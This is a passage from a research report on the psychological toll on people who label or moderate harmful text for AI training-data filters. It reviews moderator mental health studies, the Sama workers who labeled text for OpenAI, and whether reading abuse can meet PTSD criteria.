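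Labeling doesn't have to grow with the corpus, because a trained classifier can score any amount of text, but auditing does if the developer wants to limit the number of missed documents. If reviewers checked 3,000 documents from DeepSeek's corpus and found no misses, the corpus could still contain 32 million. To lower that limit to 500,000, they would have to check 192,000 documents, which would take 9,600 hours.

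### Hours of distressing reading

Most of these hours would not upset the reader. In the search for 5,000 hateful documents, reading the hateful ones once takes 250 hours, whether the reader finds them among 1.7 million random documents or among the 110,000 that a classifier ranked highest. The ranking removes only harmless text. An employer who counted total hours would record a sixteenfold saving, but the reader would see the same amount of hate speech in a much more concentrated form.

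Most of the text that Tice and colleagues flagged would be dull, and a person who read 2.3 million hours of it would be bored long before being traumatized. Technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among the most common triggers. One flagged document is a podcast transcript that is mostly an advertisement for a networking course, after which the guest says that humans would be in genocidal conflict with any other equally intelligent species.

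Estimates of how much web text is harmful vary with the definition. Mendu and colleagues classed 2.1 to 4.1 percent of web corpora as toxic. At that rate, reading the toxic part of the 550-billion-token corpus would take between 580,000 and 1.1 million hours. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) classed only 0.74 percent of its sample as offensive or inappropriate, though it counted lines instead of pages.

Neither figure measures distress. Mendu and colleagues' toxic category includes health disinformation and guides to financial fraud, which few readers would find traumatic. It leaves out what they call topical pages, such as news reports on violence. These make up another 3.4 to 10.6 percent, and some, such as a sober report about torture, can be very hard to read.

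Outsiders can't estimate how much reading the work would take for most commercial models. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases. They found that 37 met their standard for disclosing the size of the training data, but only three did so for the mix of subject areas and two for the mix of languages.

### What five dispositions would require people to read

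The table rates how distressing the reading for each disposition would be. The ratings are judgments based on the kind of text, not on clinical measurements.

| Disposition | Text that people would read | Usual distress | Worst material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Scam emails, stories about liars, essays on deceptive AI | Low | Messages from adults grooming children |
| Power-seeking | Stories about rogue computers, histories of coups, political strategy | Low | Extremist manifestos that call for killing |
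| Flattery | Advertising, fan mail, advice that tells people what they want to hear | Very low | Replies that encourage suicide or starvation |
| Cruelty | Accounts of torture, child abuse and animal abuse, bullying, gloating over victims | High | Detailed accounts by people who enjoyed the abuse |
| Bigotry | Slurs, racist jokes, conspiracy theories, extremist propaganda | Moderate to high | Celebrations of massacres |

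The difficulty of identifying deception is mostly intellectual. A reader has to work out whether a statement is false and whether the writer knew it, and a scam email may take some checking. The work is distressing when someone lies to abuse a person.

Text about power-seeking is the closest to the AI text that Tice and colleagues filtered. A novel about a computer that takes over the world may frighten adults, but it rarely traumatizes them. Terrorist writing about seizing power is more likely to, but its vocabulary is distinctive, so a developer could route it to a separate team.

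Flattery may be the slowest of the five to label, because the reader also has to look at the poem or business plan to tell whether the praise is deserved. This adds hours but not much distress, except when the text supports someone's self-destructive plans. The pro-anorexia communities that Mendu and colleagues list as toxic would supply examples.

The documents about cruelty that are worth keeping are distressing too. A survivor's testimony, a court record or a human rights report may describe the same acts as a torturer's boast, and a classifier can learn to tell them apart only if people label both kinds. If the labeled sample concentrates on these cases, as it should for the classifier to handle them well, nearly all of the 1,500 hours could be spent reading distressing material.

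Bigoted text raises the question of who should read it. *ModelCitizens* used members of the targeted groups because they may judge a post differently from outsiders, but this means asking people to read abuse of their own group. Leaving them out may let filtering mistakes go uncorrected. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Stranisci and colleagues found that a widely used list of sexual words flagged 76.8 percent of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. Readers who know the group could catch many of the mistakes, and much of what they would read in doing so is harmless.

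If ten people shared 1,500 hours of labeling for cruelty, each would read for 150 hours, or nearly four weeks full time. A hundred people would read for only 15 hours each, but ten times as many people would be exposed to accounts of torture. *Directed Social Regard* (2026), a study of hostile and supportive language in online media, employed four part-time annotators for about 20 hours a week over eight weeks, or about 160 hours each, which is close to the ten-person case. The study had separate ethics approval for the annotation because the texts might be toxic and reading them might harm the annotators' mental health.

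## What reviewing harmful material does to content moderators

Most research on people who are paid to review harmful material concerns content moderators, who see images and video as well as text. Many moderators report symptoms of trauma or depression. Researchers disagree about how many are ill and how much the amount of material they review affects their health.

### PTSD, secondary traumatic stress, burnout and moral injury

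A diagnosis of PTSD under DSM-5, the manual that the American Psychiatric Association published in 2013, requires a traumatic event, meaning actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. The patient must also have four kinds of symptoms: intrusive memories, avoidance of reminders, negative changes in thinking and mood, and heightened arousal, such as poor sleep or constant alertness to danger. The symptoms must last more than a month and cause serious distress or interfere with ordinary life.

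The DSM-5 requires exposure to a traumatic event for a PTSD diagnosis (Criterion A), but the patient need not have been present at the event. Under part A4, "repeated or extreme exposure to aversive details" of traumatic events is enough, as with police officers who repeatedly encounter the details of child abuse. A4 excludes exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures unless it is work-related. A moderator who watches execution videos on shift can therefore be diagnosed with PTSD on that basis, but someone who watches the same videos at home can't, however badly the videos affect them.

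The rule doesn't cover everything moderators see. Racist abuse that involves no death, serious injury or sexual violence is not a traumatic event under the manual's definition, so a moderator who became ill from reading it would need a different diagnosis.

Secondary traumatic stress means trauma symptoms that come from exposure to other people's suffering. The term grew out of research on therapists and social workers, and researchers usually measure the condition with a questionnaire. Its symptoms closely resemble those of PTSD. Because the term describes how the symptoms arose, a moderator whose exposure meets Criterion A4 for PTSD could have both. Vicarious trauma is a closely related term that also includes a lasting change in how people see themselves and the world.

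Burnout is emotional exhaustion, cynicism and a reduced sense of accomplishment. It doesn't require exposure to disturbing material. A call center worker with harsh targets can have it. Moral injury follows from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. A moderator who has to leave a cruel post online because the platform's rules allow it could suffer moral injury without feeling afraid.

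### What moderators describe

Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2023) interviewed 11 full-time paid moderators from eight countries for *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators*. All had reviewed child sexual abuse material.

The moderators described intrusive images of the abuse. Some had them during sex with a partner and had to stop or distract themselves. Being near children set off the same thoughts, and a couple of moderators had begun to avoid children. Others had nightmares or lay awake replaying what they had seen. One said they now saw "the world a little bit less colourful". A common way to cope was to shut down emotionally, which usually took a few months to learn. A couple of moderators then wondered whether being able to do the work meant something was wrong with them.

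Moderators also complained about quotas, poor software and managers who cared about output but seemed not to know what the work involved. These problems caused stress that had little to do with the images.

Some interviewees said that the job didn't affect them, but when the interviewers probed further, every one of them gave an example of a past or present difficulty. Moderators may underreport harm, perhaps because they feel they accepted it when they took the job, or persistent questioning may turn up some difficulty in anyone's working life. Most of the symptoms fit the four PTSD symptom categories, but the researchers didn't ask diagnostic questions, so they couldn't tell whether anyone had the disorder.

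### How many moderators report serious distress

Ruth Spence, who led the interviews, and her colleagues then surveyed moderators for *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (2024). They shared an anonymous questionnaire through professional networks and social media. Of the 213 moderators who started it, 167 finished. The questionnaire included the CORE-10, which has ten questions about anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems and daily functioning over the past week. Total scores range from 0 to 40.

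In the survey, 53 percent of respondents scored above 11, the point that separates clinical groups from the general population, and 34.6 percent were in the moderate-to-severe range. The scores measure general distress, so they don't show how many respondents had PTSD.

The earlier survey's response rate is unknown, and moderators whom the job had hurt may have been more likely to respond. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) addressed this problem by surveying a single entertainment company, where 160 of roughly 200 moderators took part. In this survey, 24.4 percent were in the moderate-to-severe range. About a third scored 13 or more, a level that suggests clinical depression, compared with nearly half in the earlier survey.

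The lower rates are consistent with self-selection having inflated the earlier figures. But the company may also have been an easier place to work. More than four in ten of its moderators saw distressing content less than once a month or never, and half of those who had moved from customer support said moderation had improved their wellbeing.

How bad these results look depends on the baseline. Spence and DeMarco cite an average CORE-10 score of 4.7 for the general population, and their moderators averaged 10.7, more than twice as high. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general population's typical score as 9.9, only slightly below the moderators' average.

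The 134 moderators whom Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed were much worse off by either standard. They came from 12 African countries and had moderated mainly for Meta or TikTok. Their average score was 21.9, and 55 percent scored in the moderate-to-severe or severe range. Over a quarter said they still used drugs or medication to cope with their mental health problems. In interviews with 15 of them, moderators also described expired work permits, secrecy agreements and hostile workplaces.

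The researchers compared their average with the 10.7 from Spence and DeMarco and concluded that African moderators suffer more than those in other regions. But the two groups differ in more than region. About two-thirds of the African respondents saw distressing content several times a day, while only 29 percent of the moderators in the other survey saw it daily. About 62 percent of the African respondents had already left the job, while the other survey covered only current staff. The researchers also recruited through moderators' own online groups, which may attract people with grievances. The comparison shows that some moderators are in a far worse state than others, but it can't separate the effect of region from those of exposure and recruitment.

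### The study that used clinical interviews

Researchers call a questionnaire score above a clinical cut-off a probable diagnosis, since a trained interviewer may reach a different conclusion. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) used both questionnaires and interviews. Microsoft paid for the research, and the paper states that the company had no role in the design, analysis or publication.

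The first part was an online survey of 166 moderators, whom the researchers reached through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. Their average age was 28, and most earned $30,000 a year or less. They spent about three hours a day on potentially distressing content. Around two-thirds had handled child abuse material, and a similar share had handled terrorism-related material.

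The second part compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people there who labeled data or provided technical support and didn't expect to see distressing content. The two groups were similar in age, education, income and working hours. Both filled in the same questionnaires as the international group and had clinical interviews, then repeated the process three months later. The table gives the results from the start of the study.

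| Measure | 166 international moderators | 19 US moderators | 26 US comparison workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD, interview | no interviews | 5.3% | 0% |
| Probable depression, questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder, interview | no interviews | 15.8% | 0% |
| Past major depression, interview | no interviews | 57.9% | 26.9% |
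| Moderate or worse physical symptoms, questionnaire | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking, questionnaire | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

The paper also gives a probable PTSD rate of 47.8 percent for the international moderators who reported a traumatic event that would meet Criterion A (43 of 90 scored above the cut-off). One passage wrongly applies this rate to the whole sample. Those 43 people make up 25.9 percent of all 166 participants.

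The 25.9 percent isn't a rate of PTSD caused by moderation, because the questionnaire asks about trauma at any time in a person's life. A car crash or an assault could account for a high score. Most of the US comparison workers also reported a qualifying trauma, although almost none had been exposed to one through work.

Five of the 19 US moderators scored above the cut-off on the PTSD questionnaire, but only one met the criteria for PTSD when interviewed. One reason may be that a questionnaire counts poor sleep and low mood whatever their cause, while an interviewer can ask whether a symptom is related to the trauma. Moderators may also have admitted less to a person than on a form. With only one case in 19, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fraction of 1 percent to about 26 percent, so the interviews don't rule out the questionnaire's figure.

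The US moderators and the comparison workers did not differ significantly in self-reported PTSD or depression. They did differ in the interviews, and the paper summarizes those differences with two large numbers.

The moderators' PTSD symptoms were mild on average. Their mean severity score was 5.61 on a scale that runs to 80, and none scored above 16. The comparison workers averaged 0.04, which made the effect size (*d*, the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of scores) 1.50, where 0.8 already counts as large. But interviewers rated symptoms only for people with a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators had one through their work, while only one comparison worker did, and that person scored 1. The other 25 counted as zeros in the average. The large effect therefore mostly reflects the fact that moderators see traumatic material and the comparison workers don't.

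The relative risk of a current mood disorder, such as major depression, was 8.22, meaning that moderators were about eight times as likely as comparison workers to have one. But only three moderators had a mood disorder, and no comparison workers did. Because a ratio can't have zero as its denominator, the figure must rest on a statistical adjustment, and a single case in the comparison group would have cut it to about four. If chance alone decided which three of the 45 people had a mood disorder, all three would be moderators about 7 percent of the time.

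Moderators were also about twice as likely as the comparison workers to have had major depression in the past. The job could have caused this, or people with a history of depression could be more likely to take or keep such work. The comparison workers drank more alcohol than the moderators.

Three months later, the moderators' PTSD symptoms, assessed by interview, were still more severe than the other group's, and one moderator again met the criteria. Moderators reported about 11 unwanted memories of work in the previous two weeks, compared with about four in the other group. The differences in depression and physical symptoms were no longer significant.

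### The Kenyan diagnoses

*Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024), a CNN article, describes medical reports that lawyers for former Facebook moderators filed in a Nairobi court in December 2024. The moderators had worked between 2019 and 2023 for Sama, the outsourcing firm that also supplied OpenAI with labeled examples of toxic text. Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, assessed 144 of them and diagnosed PTSD and other conditions, classing 81 percent as having severe PTSD.

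This is far above the one in 19 found in interviews in Seattle, and part of the gap may be real. Kanyanya said that the Kenyan moderators watched murders, suicides and sexual violence every day. They also had less money and fewer protections than moderators in Seattle. According to an affidavit quoted in The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, many were still in a "precarious emotional state" about a year after they stopped moderating.

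But the 144 moderators volunteered from a group of 185 who had already joined a legal claim, so they were not a random sample. People who feel injured are the most likely to join such a claim. If none of the 41 claimants whom Kanyanya didn't assess had severe PTSD, the rate among all claimants would drop to about 63 percent. Sama made all 260 moderators at its Nairobi hub redundant in 2023. If those 260 were the whole workforce, and only people whom Kanyanya assessed had severe PTSD, the rate would be 45 percent. The workforce over four years was probably larger, which would lower that minimum further.

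The lawsuit may also have affected the assessments. Claimants stand to gain from a serious diagnosis, and a psychiatrist who examines them for their own lawyers knows which findings would help their case. The assessments could be skewed without anyone lying. Someone who has repeatedly gone over the worst videos for a lawsuit may recall them more vividly than someone who has tried to forget them. The claimants had also lost their jobs, which is bad for mental health in any occupation. Abdelkadir and colleagues found that former moderators who had other work scored about four points lower on the CORE-10, a measure of psychological distress, than those who didn't.

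These problems cast much more doubt on the rate than on the individual diagnoses. If Kanyanya was right about most of the people he examined, more than a hundred moderators at one company were seriously ill, which is enough to show that the work can be dangerous. His figures don't support the claim by a director of Foxglove, a campaign group backing the case, that the work causes lifelong PTSD in almost everyone who does it.

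Studies of current staff have the opposite bias, because they miss people who became ill and left. Gauthier and colleagues accepted only people who were still in the role and had been there for at least three months. Among the TikTok moderators whom Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed, 47 percent of the 34 who had left were in the moderate-to-severe or severe range, compared with 32 percent of the 44 still working. The researchers read this as a sign of lasting harm, but distressed people may be more likely to leave. In either case, a survey of current staff would miss many of those in the worst condition.

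### Whether the job causes the symptoms

None of these studies measured moderators' mental health before they started the job. Gauthier and colleagues state that their results don't show that moderation causes mental health problems. Someone who was already depressed would score the same on a questionnaire as someone who became depressed because of the work.

The content of the symptoms is the best evidence that the job causes some of them. One of the Kenyan moderators developed a fear of dotted patterns after seeing an image of maggots crawling out of a decomposing hand. Moderators in the 2023 interviews had intrusive thoughts about abuse they had seen at work. A person's earlier life can make such reactions more likely, but it doesn't explain why they involve specific material from the job. General measures of distress lack this link to a particular event, so it is harder to say how much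 of a moderator's depression comes from the job and how much from debt, family trouble or the pandemic. The pandemic overlapped with part of the study by Gauthier and colleagues.

A stronger test would assess recruits before their first shift, follow them until after they leave, and compare them with similar people in other jobs. *Longitudinal Comparison of Psychological Outcomes of Professional Content Moderators*, by Savio, Balammal and colleagues, followed 311 moderators over time, but its subject was a resilience training program. The researchers work for TaskUs, an outsourcing firm that employs moderators. The survey of African moderators, published in 2026, measured each person only once.

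### Whether more exposure means more harm

If the material itself causes the harm, people who see more of it should be worse off. Researchers call this a dose-response relationship, and the evidence for it in moderators is mixed.

Both surveys by Spence and her colleagues found a link between more frequent exposure to distressing content and greater psychological distress. In the 2025 survey, moderators who saw such content daily had an average distress score of 16.9, compared with 12.7 for those who saw it weekly or monthly and 12.3 for those who saw it less often. Secondary trauma scores followed the same pattern, at 51.5, 42.8 and 42.6. Scores barely differed between the two less exposed groups, so nearly all of the increase seems to come with daily exposure. General wellbeing did not differ significantly with exposure, and 16 of the 46 people who saw distressing content daily scored in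 the healthy-to-low range.

Abdelkadir and colleagues also found that distress rose with how often moderators saw harmful material. Each step on a seven-step scale, from rarely to multiple times a day, went with 0.9 more points of distress after they allowed for factors such as time in the job, platform and gender.

Gauthier and colleagues, by contrast, found that the number of hours a day moderators spent on distressing content did not predict PTSD or depression scores in either of their samples. Poor workplace culture was associated with higher depression scores but not higher PTSD scores. Stress, frequent negative thoughts, and avoidant coping (dealing with problems through denial, distraction or drinking) were more consistent predictors.

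Some of these predictors come close to being symptoms themselves. The questionnaire on negative thoughts measures how often people think things like "I'm a loser", which depressed people often do. Negative thoughts also predicted depression three months later, but the analysis didn't adjust for initial depression, so the result may show only that depression tends to last. None of the workplace measures, including culture, predicted symptoms three months later.

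The two sets of findings are compatible, partly because the studies measured different things. Spence and her colleagues asked how often moderators saw distressing content, while Gauthier and colleagues asked for how many hours a day. Most of the international moderators in Gauthier's study would have counted as "daily" in Spence's surveys. Distress could jump when exposure becomes daily and then rise only slowly with each extra hour. Gauthier and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Most of their moderators spent about four hours a day or less on such content, possibly because employers capped it, and an effect of hours would be hard to see in so narrow a range.

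That explanation works less well for their US sample. That analysis included the comparison workers, who saw very little distressing content, so exposure varied more, but hours still didn't predict symptoms. With only about 40 people, though, it could have missed a moderate effect. The results from the larger international sample don't rule one out either. The best estimate there was 0.64 extra points of PTSD severity for each additional hour a day (95 percent confidence interval −0.64 to 1.91). At the top of that interval, four more hours a day would add nearly eight points, more than a quarter of the cut-off score for probable PTSD.

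Gauthier and colleagues also adjusted their estimate of the effect of hours of exposure for the number of intrusive memories from work and how upsetting they were. If exposure does its harm by causing those memories, adjusting for them hides the effect, just as adjusting for tar in the lungs would make smoking look safer.

The 2024 survey is ambiguous in a similar way. Its link between exposure and distress was no longer significant once the researchers also controlled for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work, and guilt about taking breaks. They concluded that a good workplace protects moderators from the material. That would mean exposure does less damage in supportive teams than in unsupportive ones, which their analysis didn't test. Bad employers may also both assign more disturbing content and treat people worse, in which case some of the apparent effect of exposure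 was an effect of the employer. Guilt about breaks might even be a symptom of distress, as the researchers suggest.

The most likely interpretation is that daily exposure raises the risk of illness, and that working conditions and personal vulnerability affect who becomes ill. *Behind the screen*, a notice from the European Union's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), similarly warns about disturbing content combined with heavy workloads, algorithmic monitoring and insecure employment.

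How the risk rises with exposure matters to anyone dividing up a labeling job, such as the 1,500 hours of reading about cruelty. If the risk jumps when exposure becomes daily, a hundred people who each read for an hour a week should be much safer than ten who read full time. If any exposure at all carries most of the risk, the larger group would be the worse choice. The existing studies can't settle this because they are about people who had moderated for months or years. The moderators in the 2024 survey averaged more than four years in the job.

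## Whether the harm carries over to people who label text

Most research on content moderators concerns people who review images and video, but annotators who label data for a pretraining filter mostly read text. Moderators' symptoms are evidence about annotators only if reading about violence can also make people ill and annotators read enough of it. It also matters whether the PTSD diagnosis covers exposure through reading, because an employer or a court may ask for a diagnosis.

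The closest real case is that of the workers at Sama in Nairobi who labeled text for OpenAI in 2021 and 2022.

### The Kenyan workers who labeled text for OpenAI

Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviewed four of the workers, who spoke anonymously. OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, and began sending it passages of text in November 2021. Sama split about three dozen workers into teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Rowe (2023), in the Guardian article *It's destroyed me completely*, put the number at 51.

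The labels were for OpenAI's toxicity detector, which could also help clean the training data of later models. OpenAI later told Perrigo that it didn't need images of child abuse as an input to its "pretraining filters". So the workers at Sama were doing, at least in part, the kind of labeling that pretraining curation relies on.

Many of the passages seemed to come from the worst parts of the internet and described child abuse, murder, suicide and torture in detail. AI systems had written some of the others, according to the Wall Street Journal podcast *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023). The workers didn't know where the text came from or, at first, that OpenAI was the client.

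Sama paid the most junior labelers 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, plus about $70 because the material was explicit. Perrigo reported take-home pay of $1.32 to $2 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and supervisors.

All four workers told Perrigo that the job had mentally scarred them. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic description of bestiality committed in front of a child. Other workers spoke to reporters under their own names later in 2023. Alex Kairu, who labeled violent text, told The Wall Street Journal that he had nightmares and pictured people cutting themselves when he saw someone holding a fork or a razor blade. Mophat Okinyi, who labeled sexual text, kept away from his stepdaughter because she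 reminded him of what he had read, and his wife left him. He described insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks in *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him* (Kantrowitz, 2023).

In July 2023 Kairu, Okinyi and two colleagues asked Kenya's parliament to investigate. ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition* quotes their list of illnesses, which includes PTSD, paranoia, depression and sexual dysfunction. OpenAI told the outlet that the work was challenging and should be done "humanely and willingly", but did not address the specific claims.

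The workers and Sama disagree about the counseling. The petitioners wrote that they received no psychological support during the contract. The four anonymous workers told Perrigo that Sama did offer sessions, but that these were unhelpful, and rare because of the pressure to be productive. Two said they could attend only group sessions. Okinyi complained that after he had spent eight hours reading about abuse, a counselor would ask how his day had been. Sama replied that workers could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups, and told The Wall Street Journal that its leaders hadn't known about the psychological effects.

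OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health. It had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that their exposure to explicit content was limited.

The work ended after about five months. In February 2022, Sama had started collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI as a separate pilot. Sama delivered 1,400, and a billing document listed some under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. OpenAI said that it had never wanted that category and had not opened the files. Sama canceled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Most labelers moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. One told Perrigo that when managers said they didn't want to expose staff to such content again, the workers replied that the work was how they provided for their families.

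### How much the workers read

The estimates of the daily workload differ by a factor of ten.

| Who gave the figure | Passages a day | Average time for each in a nine-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| Sama | 70 | 7.7 minutes |
| Three workers interviewed by Perrigo | 150 to 250 | 2.2 to 3.6 minutes |
| Okinyi, interviewed by Rowe | up to 700 | 46 seconds |

Okinyi's figure may be high because he was a quality analyst, a senior labeler who checked other people's labels. The passages also grew from at most two sentences to five or six paragraphs, according to The Wall Street Journal.

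Perrigo reports that passages ranged from around 100 words to well over 1,000. At 250 words a minute, 70 passages would take 28 minutes to read at 100 words each and more than four and a half hours at 1,000. If a worker read 250 passages in a shift at that speed, the passages can't have averaged more than 540 words, assuming no time was spent choosing labels. So even if Sama's count of 70 is right, some workers may have read for longer each day than the roughly three hours that the international moderators studied by Gauthier and colleagues spent on distressing content.

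Facebook moderators at Sama had 60 to 70 seconds to judge each photo or video, according to Coda Story (2023), or 410 to 480 items in an eight-hour shift. According to most counts, the people labeling text handled fewer items but spent longer on each.

OpenAI put the value of the contracts at about $150,000, which would buy 12,000 hours at $12.50 an hour. If Sama billed for every hour, that is about 330 hours for each of 36 workers. At 70 passages a shift, they would have covered about 93,000 passages, which fits Perrigo's report that OpenAI sent tens of thousands. At 150 to 250 a shift, the total would be 200,000 to 330,000, which fits his report only if several people labeled each passage. Developers often assign several labelers to each example, so the contract value doesn't show which rate is right. At either rate, any harm seems to have followed a few hundred hours of reading, whereas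 the moderators in the 2024 survey by Spence and her colleagues had averaged more than four years in the job.

How often people read abusive text may be a better measure of their exposure than how many words they read. *What Comes First, Job Burnout or Secondary Traumatic Stress?* reports that the most consistent predictor of secondary traumatic stress is how often people encounter other people's trauma, rather than measures such as volume. By that standard, someone who read dozens of abusive passages every day was heavily exposed.

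A developer's method for choosing examples can further increase how often labelers see harmful text. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, described how OpenAI built its moderation classifier using active learning, in which the classifier helps choose the examples that people label next. This helped them find rare kinds of harmful text. Like ranking documents with an existing classifier, it also increases the amount of abuse labelers read per hour.

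The passages Sama workers labeled resemble what someone would read to filter a corpus for cruelty or bigotry, so the case is weak evidence about harm from labeling milder categories such as flattery.

### What the Sama case can prove

As with the Facebook moderators, the best evidence that the work caused symptoms is that some of the symptoms match the material. After reading about people stabbing themselves, Kairu imagined it when he saw a razor blade. Okinyi avoided a child he loved after reading about adults abusing children.

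Okinyi told The Wall Street Journal that a text "becomes very graphic in your mind". In an interview for CJR's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* (2023), Perrigo said he was used to talking to moderators who watched videos and didn't see at first how text could traumatize anyone. One of his sources told him that after weeks and months the content seeps into the brain and won't leave.

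But we can't tell from this case how common the harm was. Reporters kept returning to the same people, and Perrigo's four anonymous workers may include some or all of the four petitioners, so these reports describe the symptoms of between four and eight people out of 36 to 51. Kanyanya clinically assessed the Facebook moderators, but no published study has done the same for this group. The petitioners wanted an investigation, had lost a bonus or a job, and had worked through the pandemic. Rowe also reported that the job included some images, not just text.

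### Studies of people who read or transcribe abuse

*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports finding no earlier work on how frequent exposure to hate speech affects the people who label it. Most of the evidence since then comes from short surveys that AI researchers attached to their own labeling projects.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) surveyed annotators of toxic text about whether the task harmed their wellbeing more than similar tasks without negative language. They answered about once every 2 hours and 45 minutes of work. Counting each person's most negative answer, 30.2 percent chose "much more" and 32.1 percent "a bit more". Another 26.4 percent said the effect was about the same, and 11.3 percent said it was smaller. These percentages would fit a group of 53 people.

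A later project, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), found far less distress among annotators who either tried to provoke a chatbot or rated its conversations. Annotators reported a worse effect on wellbeing than from similar tasks in 12 of 533 surveys (2.3 percent) in one set and 13 of 209 (6.2 percent) in another.

Part of the gap may exist because the first project used each person's worst answer, while the second counted every survey separately. If 53 people filled in the 533 surveys, about ten each, the 12 negative answers could have come from 12 different people, or 23 percent of the group. The annotators in the second project could also skip tasks, and their rules about harm were mixed in with other rules. The researchers suspected that this helped but did not test it.

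Neither survey measured symptoms. A person can find a task unpleasant and be fine the next day, so the 62.3 percent in the first project isn't comparable with the rates of distress among moderators.

*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 80 people moderated hateful comments for a fictional news site. One group saw the comments as written. For the other three, software hid the target of the abuse, softened the offensive wording, or did both and let the reader reveal the original. These three groups rated the comments as less severe, but they reported as much negative emotion and fatigue afterward as the group that read the originals. The harm may come from the meaning of a hateful sentence, which remains after the wording is changed. A single session may also have been too short to show a benefit. Every group moderated hateful comments, so the experiment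 can't separate the effect of hate from that of a tedious task.

People in other occupations also work closely with accounts of violence. *Improving Emotional Safety, Coping, and Resilience Among Women Conducting Research* reports interviews with women who study sexual and domestic violence, all of whom had experienced symptoms of secondary trauma at some point in their careers. One had absorbed a survivor's story so deeply that she pictured it happening somewhere she had lived. Transcribers may also be at risk of secondary stress and vicarious trauma, according to *Outsourcing Transcription*, but few researchers have paid attention to their psychological safety. Both groups typically hear survivors' voices, and the researchers often meet them, so their symptoms don't show what effect text alone would have.

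No study appears to have given text annotators clinical interviews, followed them for months, or compared them with people who saw the same events on video. The evidence makes it likely that reading can cause trauma symptoms in some people, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Whether the PTSD diagnosis covers reading

Criterion A4 of the DSM-5 covers work-related exposure to the details of traumatic events and does not specify a medium. An annotator who spends months reading real accounts of rape therefore meets the exposure requirement, as a police officer who reads witness statements would.

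*An Information Retrieval Approach* treats online hate speech as material that A4 covers. That is too broad, because a post that describes or threatens a killing could qualify, but a string of slurs would not.

Invented events are a harder problem because the manual's phrase "actual or threatened death," read literally, excludes a murder in a short story or one that a language model made up. Some of the Sama passages were machine-written, and the workers didn't know which. Two people with the same nightmares could therefore receive different diagnoses depending on whether the events they read about had happened, which neither could check.

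Annotators who don't meet the PTSD criterion can still have another illness, such as depression, so a compensation scheme that covered only PTSD would miss some people harmed by labeling.

### Judging intent and reading machine-written abuse

An annotator who only marks slurs can skim, but deciding whether a writer enjoys cruelty or is exposing it requires reading closely and thinking about what the writer wanted. In March 2022 a Sama worker was labeling an erotic story in which a villain rapes Batman's sidekick, Robin, who later in the scene begins to reciprocate. The worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether this counted as sexual violence, and the documents that Perrigo saw contain no reply. To notice the problem, the worker had to follow the scene to the end and think about what each character wanted.

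Image moderators have more ways than text labelers to limit their exposure to harmful material. Park and colleagues cite experiments in which moderators judged blurred or gray images about as accurately as the originals and felt better. Blurring text makes it unreadable. Software can paraphrase text instead, but a paraphrase may remove the tone that shows what the writer intended.

Machine-written scenes of abuse have no real victim, which removes one source of distress that moderators describe. Coda Story interviewed a Facebook moderator who recognized friends among the dead in a video from Ethiopia, and a TikTok moderator who lay awake wondering whether two women she had seen beaten by a mob were still alive. A reader who knows that a model invented a scene has no victim to recognize or worry about, so telling annotators which passages are synthetic might help.

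This knowledge doesn't remove all the stress, though. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes a virtual reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated woman whenever she made a mistake. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker but still present when she communicated only by text. The participants caused the simulated pain rather than reading about it, so the result applies more closely to people who attack models than to people who label documents. No study seems to have compared the effects of machine-written and human-written abuse on annotators.

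### Writing harmful prompts

In the pretraining experiments by Tice and colleagues and by Maini and colleagues, language models wrote the harmful examples. People still have to test whether a curated model behaves better under attack, and some do this by red-teaming. A red-teamer may have to study an extremist group's language to imitate it, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024).

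*When Testing AI Tests Us* argues that acting out harm can hurt people in ways that reading about it doesn't. It relies mostly on analogies. American veterans who had killed someone had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers controlled for how much violence each had seen. Slaughterhouse workers report intrusive thoughts, depression and anxiety. Actors who played seriously ill patients for medical students began to have some of the symptoms in their own lives.

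The comparison between red-teamers and soldiers is weak, because a veteran's guilt is about a real death, while a red-teamer knows that nobody has been hurt. Actors are a closer comparison, since they also know that the scene is invented.

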